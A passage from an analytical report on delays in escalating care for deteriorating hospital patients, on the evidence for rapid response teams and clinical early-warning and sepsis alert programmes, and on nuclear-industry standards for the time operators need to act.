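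More measurement doesn't always lead to more calls for help. Another study in Difonzo's review compared wards that had automated monitors with ordinary wards. The monitored wards had more complete records of vital signs (96% compared with 74%), but failure to escalate was also more common (81% compared with 53%). Part of that gap may arise because researchers can count a failure only if somebody recorded a reading that met the criteria, so a ward that seldom measures vital signs will seem to have few failures.

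### How common late calls are

Across nine studies, Difonzo found that calls for help were late or missing for between 21.4% and 57% of patients who met the criteria for a call. Researchers' definitions of a delay ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours. For part of their study, Shearer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a patient to have met the criteria for at least 4 of the 24 hours before a cardiac arrest or an unplanned admission to intensive care.

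Boniatti and colleagues (2014), whose work Difonzo summarises, examined 1,481 calls and counted a call as late if it came between 30 minutes and 24 hours after the patient first met the criteria. Staff called late for 21.4% of patients. Of these patients, 61.8% died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of those for whom staff called promptly.

A Portuguese hospital had almost the same share of late calls but no clear difference in deaths. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, studied 285 calls. They defined a call as late if it was made more than 15 minutes after the patient met the criteria, although their results describe criteria present in the previous six hours. By this count, 63 calls (22.1%) were late. In hospital, 54.0% of patients with late calls died, compared with 50.5% of the others. The paper concludes that mortality was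 higher after late calls, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few late calls, the data are consistent with anything from about 10 percentage points fewer deaths after late calls to 17 points more.

The comparison group also makes this result hard to interpret. Of the 222 calls that were not late, 65 were for cardiac arrest, and these patients had a high risk of death however quickly staff called.

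Some newer research measures delay in hours instead of using a cut-off. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, studied 3,214 patients at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half of them had met the criteria in the 24 hours before the call. Each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days (95% confidence interval 2% to 5%). If that rate held for 12 hours, a patient's risk of death would rise from 20% to about 26%. The main analysis adjusted for age, cancer and whether the patient had come for surgery, but not for how ill the patient was.

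Delays later in the process show a similar pattern. *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, a meta-analysis, found 61% higher odds of death when patients reached intensive care late, though the studies it pools also use different definitions of "late".

### When the delay begins

On an ordinary ward, the recorded delay starts at the first abnormal reading, which can come hours after the patient begins to deteriorate. At the Portuguese hospital, most wards took a standard set of readings every six hours. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 19:00. If the ward measures hourly, finds the fall at 20:00 and calls the team at 21:00, the recorded delay is one hour. If the ward next measures at midnight and calls at 00:10, the recorded delay is ten minutes, even though the patient has waited more than five hours.

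The choice of criteria matters as much. Researchers at three hospitals in Pennsylvania tested this on 2,725 calls, using the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART) score, which combines several vital signs with age. For each of four scores, from mild abnormality (12) to severe (24), they measured how long before the call a patient first reached that score, looking back 24 hours. The last four columns of the table show the share of patients who died or moved to hospice care within seven days, by length of delay.

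| CART score that starts the clock | Patients who reached it | Median delay | Under 1 h | 1–3 h | 4–11 h | 12 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 59% | 18 h | 18% | 24% | 28% | 30% |
| 16 | 47% | 15 h | 17% | 26% | 30% | 32% |
| 20 | 33% | 10 h | 21% | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| 24 | 23% | 5 h | 28% | 35% | 38% | 37% |

The median delay was 18 hours or 5 hours, depending on the threshold. By contrast, *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* reports a median of 3 minutes between deterioration and the call, among 3,841 patients who went to intensive care or a step-down unit after a call. Differences in staff speed can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the two studies must have measured the delay from different starting points. A delay measured from when somebody notices the problem leaves out all the hours before that.

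In the Pennsylvania data, mortality rose with delay for roughly the first four hours and then levelled off. Compared with a delay of less than one hour, the adjusted odds of death at a score of 20 were 2.3 times as high after 1 to 3 hours and 2.1 times as high after 12 hours or more. One explanation is that the review window for these patients closes within a few hours, so further delay adds little harm. Another is that patients who can wait 12 hours have illnesses that progress more slowly. The researchers chose the time bands after looking at the curves, which tends to make the differences between bands look larger than they are.

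The link between delay and death was weaker at a score of 24. It may already have been too late for the team to make much difference, or there may have been too few such patients to show an effect.

### Why late calls and deaths go together

Some patients are both harder to judge and more likely to die. A patient with chronic lung disease may have low oxygen every day, so a low reading gives the nurse less reason to call. In Pennsylvania, the patients with longer delays had somewhat more chronic illness on admission. The researchers there suggest that one type of emergency, acute respiratory failure, may also lead to both later calls and more deaths.

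Staff may also wait on purpose when a patient is close to death and has agreed to limits on treatment, because nobody may want the team called. At the Portuguese hospital, 14.3% of patients with late calls already had such limits, compared with 9.9% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

Most studies also include only patients for whom staff eventually called, which can make delays look more harmful than they are. Suppose that 200 similar patients meet the criteria for a call, and that 12 in every 100 will die whatever staff do. Staff call at once for the first 100, and 12% of them die. For the other 100, staff wait. Sixty improve within a few hours, so nobody calls, and the remaining 40 get a late call. Twelve of those 40 die, or 30%. Mortality is therefore two and a half times as high after a late call, even though the delay caused no deaths.

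There is also a bias in the opposite direction. A patient whose heart stops ten minutes after the first bad reading can't have a long delay, so the fastest deaths count as prompt calls. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

*The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (Føns-Sønderskov, Kodal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the higher risk of death after delays of more than 15 minutes implies that rapid response systems save lives. That follows only if the delays caused the extra deaths. They quite likely caused some of them, since treatments for sepsis and respiratory failure work better early, but these studies can't show how many.

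### Why staff who recognise the danger do not call

Shearer and colleagues got usable answers from 83 of their interviews about why people had not called for help. The most common reason, given by 45 people (54%), was that the ward had the situation under control. Another 25 said the intensive care team already knew about the patient but had no free bed. Only one person felt too junior to call.

About half of the staff said they were waiting for a doctor to review the patient, and about half said treatment or tests had delayed the call. In terms of the time condition, they kept inspecting after they knew enough to act. Each further test might have been reasonable by itself, but it used up time the team would need.

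They also had some grounds for confidence. When the researchers checked the charts of all 570 adult ward patients on one day in 2009, 23 had met the criteria in the previous 24 hours, and staff had not called the team for 10 of them. Only one of the 23 had a serious adverse event. A nurse who decides that a patient can wait will therefore nearly always be right, and she will learn from experience to wait again. But the researchers called the team for one of the 10 patients staff had not called about, and that patient went to intensive care and had emergency surgery the same day.

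These interviews are limited evidence of what caused the delays. Most took place after a patient had come to harm, and people may find it easier to say they had things under control than to say they were afraid. Shearer and colleagues also didn't interview staff who had called promptly, who may have felt just as confident or just as worried about their colleagues' reactions.

Hierarchy plays a larger role in other research. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies with 599 participants. In eight of the studies, staff said they had to get past a hierarchy before they could call for help. Some ward doctors had reprimanded nurses for bypassing them. In two surveys in Difonzo's review, 72% and 76% of nurses said they would ring the ward doctor before the team.

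This habit might explain why Boniatti and colleagues found that doctors' calls were late more often than nurses' calls (29.2% compared with 17.6%). If a nurse rings the doctor first and the doctor later calls the team, the late call is counted as the doctor's, even if most of the delay came before the doctor arrived. Another possible explanation is that doctors are more confident that they can manage alone.

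**Fear of criticism.** In Melbourne, 22 of the 83 staff expected a negative or hostile reaction from doctors if they called, and 11 expected one from nurses. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, who worried that the rapid response team would find nothing seriously wrong and think less of them. The hospital announced calls over a loudspeaker, which made a mistaken call feel public. The nurses also said that kind treatment on one call made the next one easier. The interviewer belonged to that team, and three of the nurses knew it, so they may have played down their complaints.

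Workload can delay a call even when the nurse isn't afraid. The Ontario nurses liked to take blood, give medicines and ask a colleague before calling. They also hesitated when they thought the team was busy. One said that staff hear the announcement when a call begins but never learn when it ends, so they may hold back after the team is free.

Night shifts seem to delay noticing deterioration more than calling for help. One of the Ontario nurses said that nurses have more patients at night and may take longer to see a change, but then call sooner because fewer doctors are around to ask. Difonzo's review includes a study in which staff often missed scheduled measurements at night. Sundararajan and colleagues cite an Australian study in which 45% of calls came in the 12 hours from 8 p.m., with no difference between day and night in failure to escalate. This is some evidence that staff are not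 more reluctant to call at night, but if they take fewer readings at night, some failures will go unrecorded.

### Whether the teams save lives

A trial can avoid many of the problems of comparing early and late calls. The largest trial, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005), randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before. The 12 hospitals with a new team spent four months training staff, and the researchers then counted events for six months.

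| Per 1,000 admissions | No new team | New team | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |
| Any of these three events | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. The combined rate was 9% lower with a team, which could easily be due to chance. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) gives the trial's small size as the most likely reason it found no significant benefit. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a 30% reduction, but events were rarer and hospitals more varied than they expected. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Existing cardiac arrest teams at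 the comparison hospitals may also have done some of the same work.

Late and missing calls could hide a real benefit from the team. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If staff call for 30% of patients heading for an adverse event, and the team prevents a third of the events it is called to, the total number of events falls by just 10%. The true calling rate may have been higher, because the 30% leaves out patients who improved after a call and never needed intensive care. Some other patients met the criteria less than 15 minutes before the event, too late for most teams to help.

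Later reviews have not settled whether rapid response systems reduce cardiac arrests or improve survival. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, found 29 studies, of which only five were randomised trials or used other relatively strong designs. Allan, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients*, a draft review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, found the studies too different to pool. None of the three randomised trials, including MERIT, showed a significant fall in cardiac arrests, whereas 39 of 56 observational studies did. None of the eight studies of survival to discharge showed a significant improvement. The review only weakly recommends that hospitals consider a rapid response system to reduce cardiac arrests.

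One of the trials shows how observational studies can mislead. After a hospital introduced a critical care outreach service, the share of patients who received resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61%. Once the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no effect, though the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.48. In MERIT, too, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups of hospitals combined. In a before-and-after comparison, all of the improvement at the hospitals with teams would have appeared to be due to the teams.

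Rapid response teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests, particularly where staff call them often, but no good trial evidence shows that they reduce deaths. The MERIT trial compared hospitals with and without a team, so it does not show whether staff should call one an hour earlier.

### Time to act and authority to act

Required review time also includes the time other people take to respond to a call. In the study of 3,841 patients, the team typically arrived 3 minutes after the call. At a Nigerian hospital described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system*, the average was 13 minutes, and nobody came to 11 of 95 calls because team members were busy with other duties. A hospital that measured only how quickly its nurses assess patients would leave out this time.

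Each person whose permission the reviewer needs adds to the delay, because they take time to reach and time to decide. Suppose a nurse needs 40 minutes to notice a problem, inspect the patient, decide what to do and get treatment started. If she must first persuade a junior doctor, who then asks a senior one, and each takes 10 minutes to reach and 5 to decide, the total rises to 70 minutes. If treatment must start within 60 minutes, these two approvals make it 10 minutes late.

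Most rapid response systems already let any worried staff member call, but nurses still ask first, so the permission they need may be informal. Staff in O'Neill and colleagues' review said that a clear protocol gave them a "license to escalate", but interviews can't measure how many minutes that saves. At a hospital in Difonzo's review, 40.3% of calls were late in an early group of patients, compared with 22% in another group five years later. Staff there may have learned that they could call without trouble, though other things probably changed as well.

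Reviewers who are given more authority to call the team will also call it for more patients who would have recovered anyway. Software that calls the team automatically avoids delays from a nurse's hesitation, but it can also add unnecessary calls. Each of these calls occupies staff whom another patient may need, so longer waits for the team can offset the time saved by deciding faster.

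## Hospital programmes that leave people time to review

A hospital can relieve the bedside nurse of deciding whether to call for help without leaving the decision to software. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health care provider with 21 hospitals, does this by having remote nurses review every alert in its Advance Alert Monitor programme. This programme is the clearest attempt to give reviewers enough time. Studies of it and four other programmes all report fewer deaths, though only two of the five studies are randomised trials.

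### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Once an hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse outside the hospital gets an alert and reads the patient's chart. Ward staff do not see the score. In an earlier pilot at two hospitals they did, but Kaiser removed it from their screens when it expanded the programme, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*

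If the chart supports the alert, the remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse and they go over the case together. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. Afterwards the remote nurse checks the chart to confirm that this happened. A bedside nurse who would hesitate to call the team therefore no longer has to start the process.

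The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document the result. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), compliance has consistently been above 90%. That figure comes from notes in the record, so it measures whether nurses responded in time but not how well they assessed the patient.

The model predicts deterioration at any point in the next 12 hours, so if the events were spread evenly, a quarter would happen before the three-hour limit. The arrangement suits patients who get worse over many hours, but ward staff still have to call the team themselves when a patient collapses suddenly.

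**Spare capacity.** The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day at each hospital and fewer than two an hour for the whole remote team. Rapid response nurses have no patients of their own, and each hospital has the equivalent of 4.2 full-time posts, enough to keep one nurse on duty at all hours. If each alert takes that nurse an hour, alerts fill less than a tenth of the shift, and a new alert will seldom have to wait for an earlier one. The nurses spend much of the remaining time visiting high-risk patients, and they can interrupt these visits.

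Kaiser keeps the number of alerts low by accepting that the model will miss many patients. At the chosen threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%. The threshold was reached in 8% of eligible hospital stays, whereas 32% of patients in the Yale New Haven data reached a NEWS of 5.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many alerts staff can answer. If nurses respond to 90% of alerts within three hours, and do so equally often for patients who are deteriorating, about 44% of those patients get both an alert and a timely response (49% × 90%). If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 80%, but the extra work meant nurses answered only half of the alerts in time, that share would fall to 40%, and staff would have far more false alerts to check.

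### What happened to Kaiser's patients

Kaiser started the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and his team (2020) used stored records to work out which patients would have set off an alert at hospitals that did not yet have the programme. They compared 15,487 hospital stays that had a live alert with 28,462 that did not.

| | With the programme | Without it | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
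|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |

The percentages are unadjusted. Those for intensive care cover the current hospital stay, while the relative risk covers 30 days. Escobar's team estimates that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. Patients who never set off an alert did no worse (relative risk of death 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so there is no sign that the programme drew attention away from them.

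The rollout was only partly random. Kaiser put the three hospitals with the highest expected numbers of deaths and other outcomes first, in random order. It scheduled the other 16 by geography and when its implementation teams were available. Every hospital also started without the programme and later adopted it, so patients with live alerts were treated later, on average, than the comparison patients. Any other improvement in care over those years could look like an effect of the alerts. The analysis adjusts for time trends, differences between hospitals and how ill patients were, but its result depends on how well those adjustments work.

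Unadjusted mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals. This is encouraging, but some of the largest drops came at hospitals where the programme had run for only about three months by the end of the study. At one of them, mortality fell from 23% to 9%, but there were only 109 stays after the programme started, and rates based on so few stays vary a lot by chance.

Missing data may also have made the programme look better. Escobar's team counted missing outcomes as favourable, and the longest follow-up was 3.6 years, the length of the study. If follow-up stopped when the study did, some deaths after alerts in the last month would be missing, all from hospitals that had the programme by then. Roughly 1,000 stays a month reached the threshold, so this could explain less than one percentage point of the difference.

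A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the programme changed in patients' care. Escobar's team found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or what patients had decided about resuscitation. They also could not establish exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. They say a broad change in hospital culture might explain the lower mortality. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that longer review windows were the reason.

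### Confirming sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland, alerts the doctor or advanced practice clinician treating the patient instead of relying on dedicated reviewers. The clinician can open a page that explains why the software flagged the patient for possible sepsis, and then record whether the patient has it.

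Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed 469,419 hospital visits over two years. The sepsis alert system flagged 6.7% of all visits and 82% of those with sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated.

The workload was light, with 1,965 clinicians evaluating alerts on 28,243 visits over two years, or about 14 visits each. Even so, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert on time when there had been many in the previous 24 hours. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads at those hours may make dismissing an alert seem quicker than evaluating it properly.

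When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00 hours). In a later study of the same system, published in 2022, Adams and colleagues found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among septic patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

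These comparisons can't show that fast review caused the difference. A clinician who confirms an alert already believes the patient has sepsis and is likely to order antibiotics for that reason. Henry and colleagues also found that clinicians dismissed alerts more often when septic patients lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Both kinds of patient are harder to diagnose, and the severely ill ones are more likely to die however quickly a clinician reads the alert.

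An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them will die, while another 100 have sepsis that is hard to recognise and 20% will die. Clinicians quickly confirm 90 of the obvious cases and 30 of the others, and confirmation does not affect survival. Mortality is then 12.5% among the 120 patients confirmed quickly and 18.8% among the other 80, a gap of over 6 percentage points that fast review did not cause. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the record does not contain everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

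The people who evaluated TREWS had a financial interest in it. Suchi Saria, one of two senior authors on the 2021 paper, is affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI software. This is a reason to want an independent trial, though it does not make the results wrong.

Clinicians who review an alert quickly can also reach the wrong conclusion. They confirmed sepsis in only 71% of the septic patients whose alerts they evaluated. They were asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some of the other 29% may not have developed it yet. When an alert comes early, a clinician can correctly answer "no" and nobody then revisits the answer.

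### Two randomised trials

The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) warns staff without requiring them to respond. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to take extra measurements and write extra notes, often before the vital signs look alarming. The system's model uses these patterns in nurses' documentation to predict deterioration over the next 24 hours, and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the team can see the icon and click on it to see the reasons for the score. The hospitals' rules about when to call for help stayed the same.

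In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States to show the icon or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which suggests that staff acted on the warning. NEJM Clinician reports mortality of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

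Those percentages include only deaths that were the patient's first recorded event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later, the analysis counted the transfer and not the death. Since the icon increased transfers, some deaths could have dropped out of the count, but not enough to explain the whole result. At the comparison group's rate, 314 patients in the icon group would have died, 133 more than the 181 who did. The icon group had only about 58 more transfers than expected, so even if all of those patients had died, it would still have had about 75 fewer deaths than expected.

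Chance differences between the units are harder to rule out. The comparison group included 12 intensive care units and the icon group 9. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for time in intensive care, but intensive care units also differ in how ill their patients are. A reduction of about a third is surprisingly large for a coloured icon. The trial supports the idea that a quiet, early warning can help, but other hospitals may see a smaller effect.

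The Saudi SCREEN trial tested a much simpler model with more intrusive alerts. The model, qSOFA, is a short version of the SOFA score and gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours set off an alert. A pop-up asked the bedside nurse to notify the doctor and document having done so, and the charge nurse got an audible notification on a mobile device. When the doctor next opened the patient's file, another pop-up asked whether the patient had sepsis. Answering "yes" turned off the alerts for 24 hours, and answering "no" turned them off for 12.

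Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) set out the design in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. They describe no deadline for the doctor's answer, but managers could see on a dashboard how long each ward took to respond and received reports every two weeks. The researchers divided 45 wards at five hospitals into nine groups and switched on the alerts for one group at a time, in random order. Until a ward's turn came, the software recorded alerts for that ward without sending them.

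The trial covered 60,055 patients. With screening, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The unadjusted rates show no reduction, at 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews. The rates needed adjusting because patients with screening were admitted later on average and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial. On admission, 11.8% of patients with screening were diagnosed with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those without. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on how well the statistical model corrects for the pandemic and other changes over time.

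The changes in care also look small next to the estimated benefit. The trial reported that hospitals would have to screen 206 patients to prevent one death, which implies about 143 deaths prevented. After an alert, 14.4% of patients with screening had intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those without, a difference of about 330 patients. Fluids for 330 people are unlikely to have prevented 143 deaths, so either other changes in care prevented many of them or the estimate is too high.

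Screening may also have done harm. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were more common, as were new kidney dialysis and emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest. The pandemic could explain some of this. But a hospital that makes staff respond faster to possible sepsis will also treat more people who don't have it.

### Before-and-after studies

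COMPOSER, a deep-learning model used at two emergency departments in San Diego, predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. The developers chose to alert nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and seldom have the right chart open. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, a message lists the main factors behind the prediction. The nurse can record that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately. The model can also classify a case as "indeterminate" when the data look unlike anything in its training data, which reduces false alarms.

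*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without giving a reason, and for more than half they said they would notify the doctor. In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%) in a statistical forecast based on data from before the launch.

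The observed figure is only just outside that interval. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. That rise is plausible because the five months included winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two departments. Both departments used the model, so the study had no comparison group during the same months.

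A newer study of the Epic sepsis model has the same weakness. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, covers 101,138 stays at one health system, which made the model visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, inpatient mortality was 1.21%, compared with a predicted 1.82%. A one-third reduction in deaths among all inpatients would be an extraordinarily large effect for a sepsis tool. Long stays, antibiotic use and sepsis also became less common, so the patients in those four months were probably healthier to begin with.

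Pooling such studies doesn't remove their shared weaknesses. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of systems that alert somebody besides the bedside nurse. Only two were randomised, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. Cardiac arrests were 40% less common with the systems (risk ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.85), but this result comes from two before-and-after studies. The reduction in hospital deaths was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.80, 0.62 to 1.05). The search ended in April 2024, before the results of CONCERN and SCREEN appeared.

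*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 studies, 21 of them not randomised. It found 19% lower mortality with sepsis alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 0.71 to 0.91), and patients also got antibiotics sooner.

### What the programmes have in common

The programmes give staff very different amounts of warning:

| Programme | How far ahead it predicts | Time allowed for a response | Load on reviewers | Dedicated reviewers | What reviewers may do |
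|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | 12 hours | 3 hours | About 2 alerts a day per hospital | Yes | Assess the patient and call the doctor |
| TREWS | No fixed period | No stated limit; researchers counted 3 hours as timely | About 14 evaluations per clinician in two years | No | Confirm or dismiss, and order treatment |
| CONCERN | 24 hours | No response required | An icon, with no interruptions | No | Whatever their role already allowed |
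| SCREEN | Flags signs already present | No stated limit | Probably less than one alert a day per ward | No | Nurse notifies the doctor, who assesses the patient |
| COMPOSER | 4 hours | No stated limit | 1.65 alerts per nurse per month | No | Nurse dismisses the alert or notifies the doctor |

These programmes all place a light load on each reviewer. A nurse who gets one or two alerts a month can take each one seriously, unlike staff on the children's unit, where an alarm sounded every three or four minutes. Alerts also rarely have to wait for review, which may be why systems that gave little or no advance warning could still do well.

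Several programmes also check whether anybody responded. Kaiser's remote nurses read the chart afterwards, the Saudi hospitals sent wards their response times, and the San Diego team gave nurses frequent feedback. These checks matter because a person who recognises the danger may still not act.

Dedicated reviewers are less common, and researchers disagree about whether they are worth the cost. Henry and colleagues accept that dedicated reviewers ensure somebody looks at each alert, but argue that this approach is hard to extend to many conditions. They prefer accurate alerts that the treating clinician can handle. Escobar's team points out that Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which many other hospitals may be unable to do. Clinicians can handle alerts themselves as long as there are few. If a hospital adds separate models for sepsis, kidney failure and falls,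 each with a modest number of alerts, the total may become too large for clinicians to handle without a dedicated reviewer.

Giving staff authority to act may save more time than giving them a better model. Arabi and colleagues cite a hospital that trained staff to recognise sepsis and allowed nurses to call the rapid response team when they suspected it. The median time from meeting the qSOFA criteria to the team's involvement fell from 11.8 hours to 1.7. This reduction of about ten hours exceeds the median warning time of version 2 of the Epic model at three of the four health systems in its largest test. This was another before-and-after study, and the hospital changed training and authority together, so the effect of authority alone is unknown.

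Sending alerts to the right people may not be enough to reduce deaths. Escobar's team describes a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts went to a rapid response team. Patients went home sooner, but mortality and transfers to intensive care did not change. In another study, by Bedoya and colleagues, a hospital automated NEWS and found no improvement in either outcome. Clinicians there complained of too many alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored the score, which fits the pattern of overloaded reviewers.

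None of these studies varied how long staff had to respond, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from longer review windows. Kaiser could test this by randomly assigning hospitals to a one-hour or a three-hour limit while keeping the model, threshold and staffing the same. It would also have to record when nurses opened each alert, reached the patient and called the doctor, and when treatment began. Kaiser's standard is already three hours, so no patient would have to wait longer than the current rules allow.

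## Existing rules that depend on how much time a person has

Kaiser set its three-hour limit for its own nurses. In several other fields, regulators and standards bodies have decided how much time people must have before a safety plan may rely on them. Some specify a number of minutes or seconds, and others require only that people have enough time. The rules differ most in what happens when people have too little time.

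### Nuclear power: how many minutes operators must have

Reactor designers have to decide which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), usually cited as ANSI/ANS-58.8, bases this choice on time. It sets minimum times that a plant's design must allow for operator actions before a safety analysis may "credit" them, which means assuming that operators will carry them out. If an action is needed sooner, it has to be automatic. The times are only for design, and operators are not supposed to pace themselves by them.

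Each minimum has one part for diagnosis and one for action. The second part depends on the number of separate manipulations (n), such as closing a valve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, list the values:

| How often a reactor is expected to have such an event | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
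| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

Operators get more time for rarer events, presumably because they have less practice with them. The figures come from simulator measurements of crews, sponsored by the American electricity industry's research institute and the reactor builder Westinghouse. They are estimates at the 95% level, so they cover slow crews as well as average ones. The standard therefore corresponds to an F of roughly 0.95 in the time condition, at least in a simulator.

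Britain and Korea allow longer. According to *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from the British nuclear regulator (ONR), a plant should stay within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system. Korean safety analyses also assume that nobody acts for 30 minutes. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor engineering company, consider this too cautious because the calculated accident gets worse the longer nobody is assumed to act. For a break in one particular coolant pipe, the 1994 standard would reduce the 30 minutes to 14 or 7, depending on how common the analyst thinks such breaks are. Lee and colleagues add that somebody would first have to check whether the standard suits Korean plants.

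The evidence behind the standard has been hard to examine. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed endorsing the standard in 1995, but the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against this because it could not review the technical basis. The committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) shows that it had the same concern five years later.

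The NRC had been considering a compulsory time criterion since 1978. In its 1982 analysis, described in *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the NRC assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful period just after an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Automating more actions would have cost an estimated $72 million across 143 plants, and the analysts thought their benefit-to-cost ratio could be too high or too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, on the grounds that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

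The current edition of the ANS standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track time limits for manual actions.

Although the NRC never made the 1994 times compulsory, it used an earlier edition of the standard to judge changes at individual plants. NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) describes two cases. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, a new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to another water source after a small pipe break. The switch took more than ten manual actions. If each counts as one manipulation, the 1994 formula gives more than 11 minutes just for carrying them out, even in the most lenient class. The company had no adequate evidence that operators could finish in time in the worst case, in which a valve fails to close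 automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis left out plausible operator errors.

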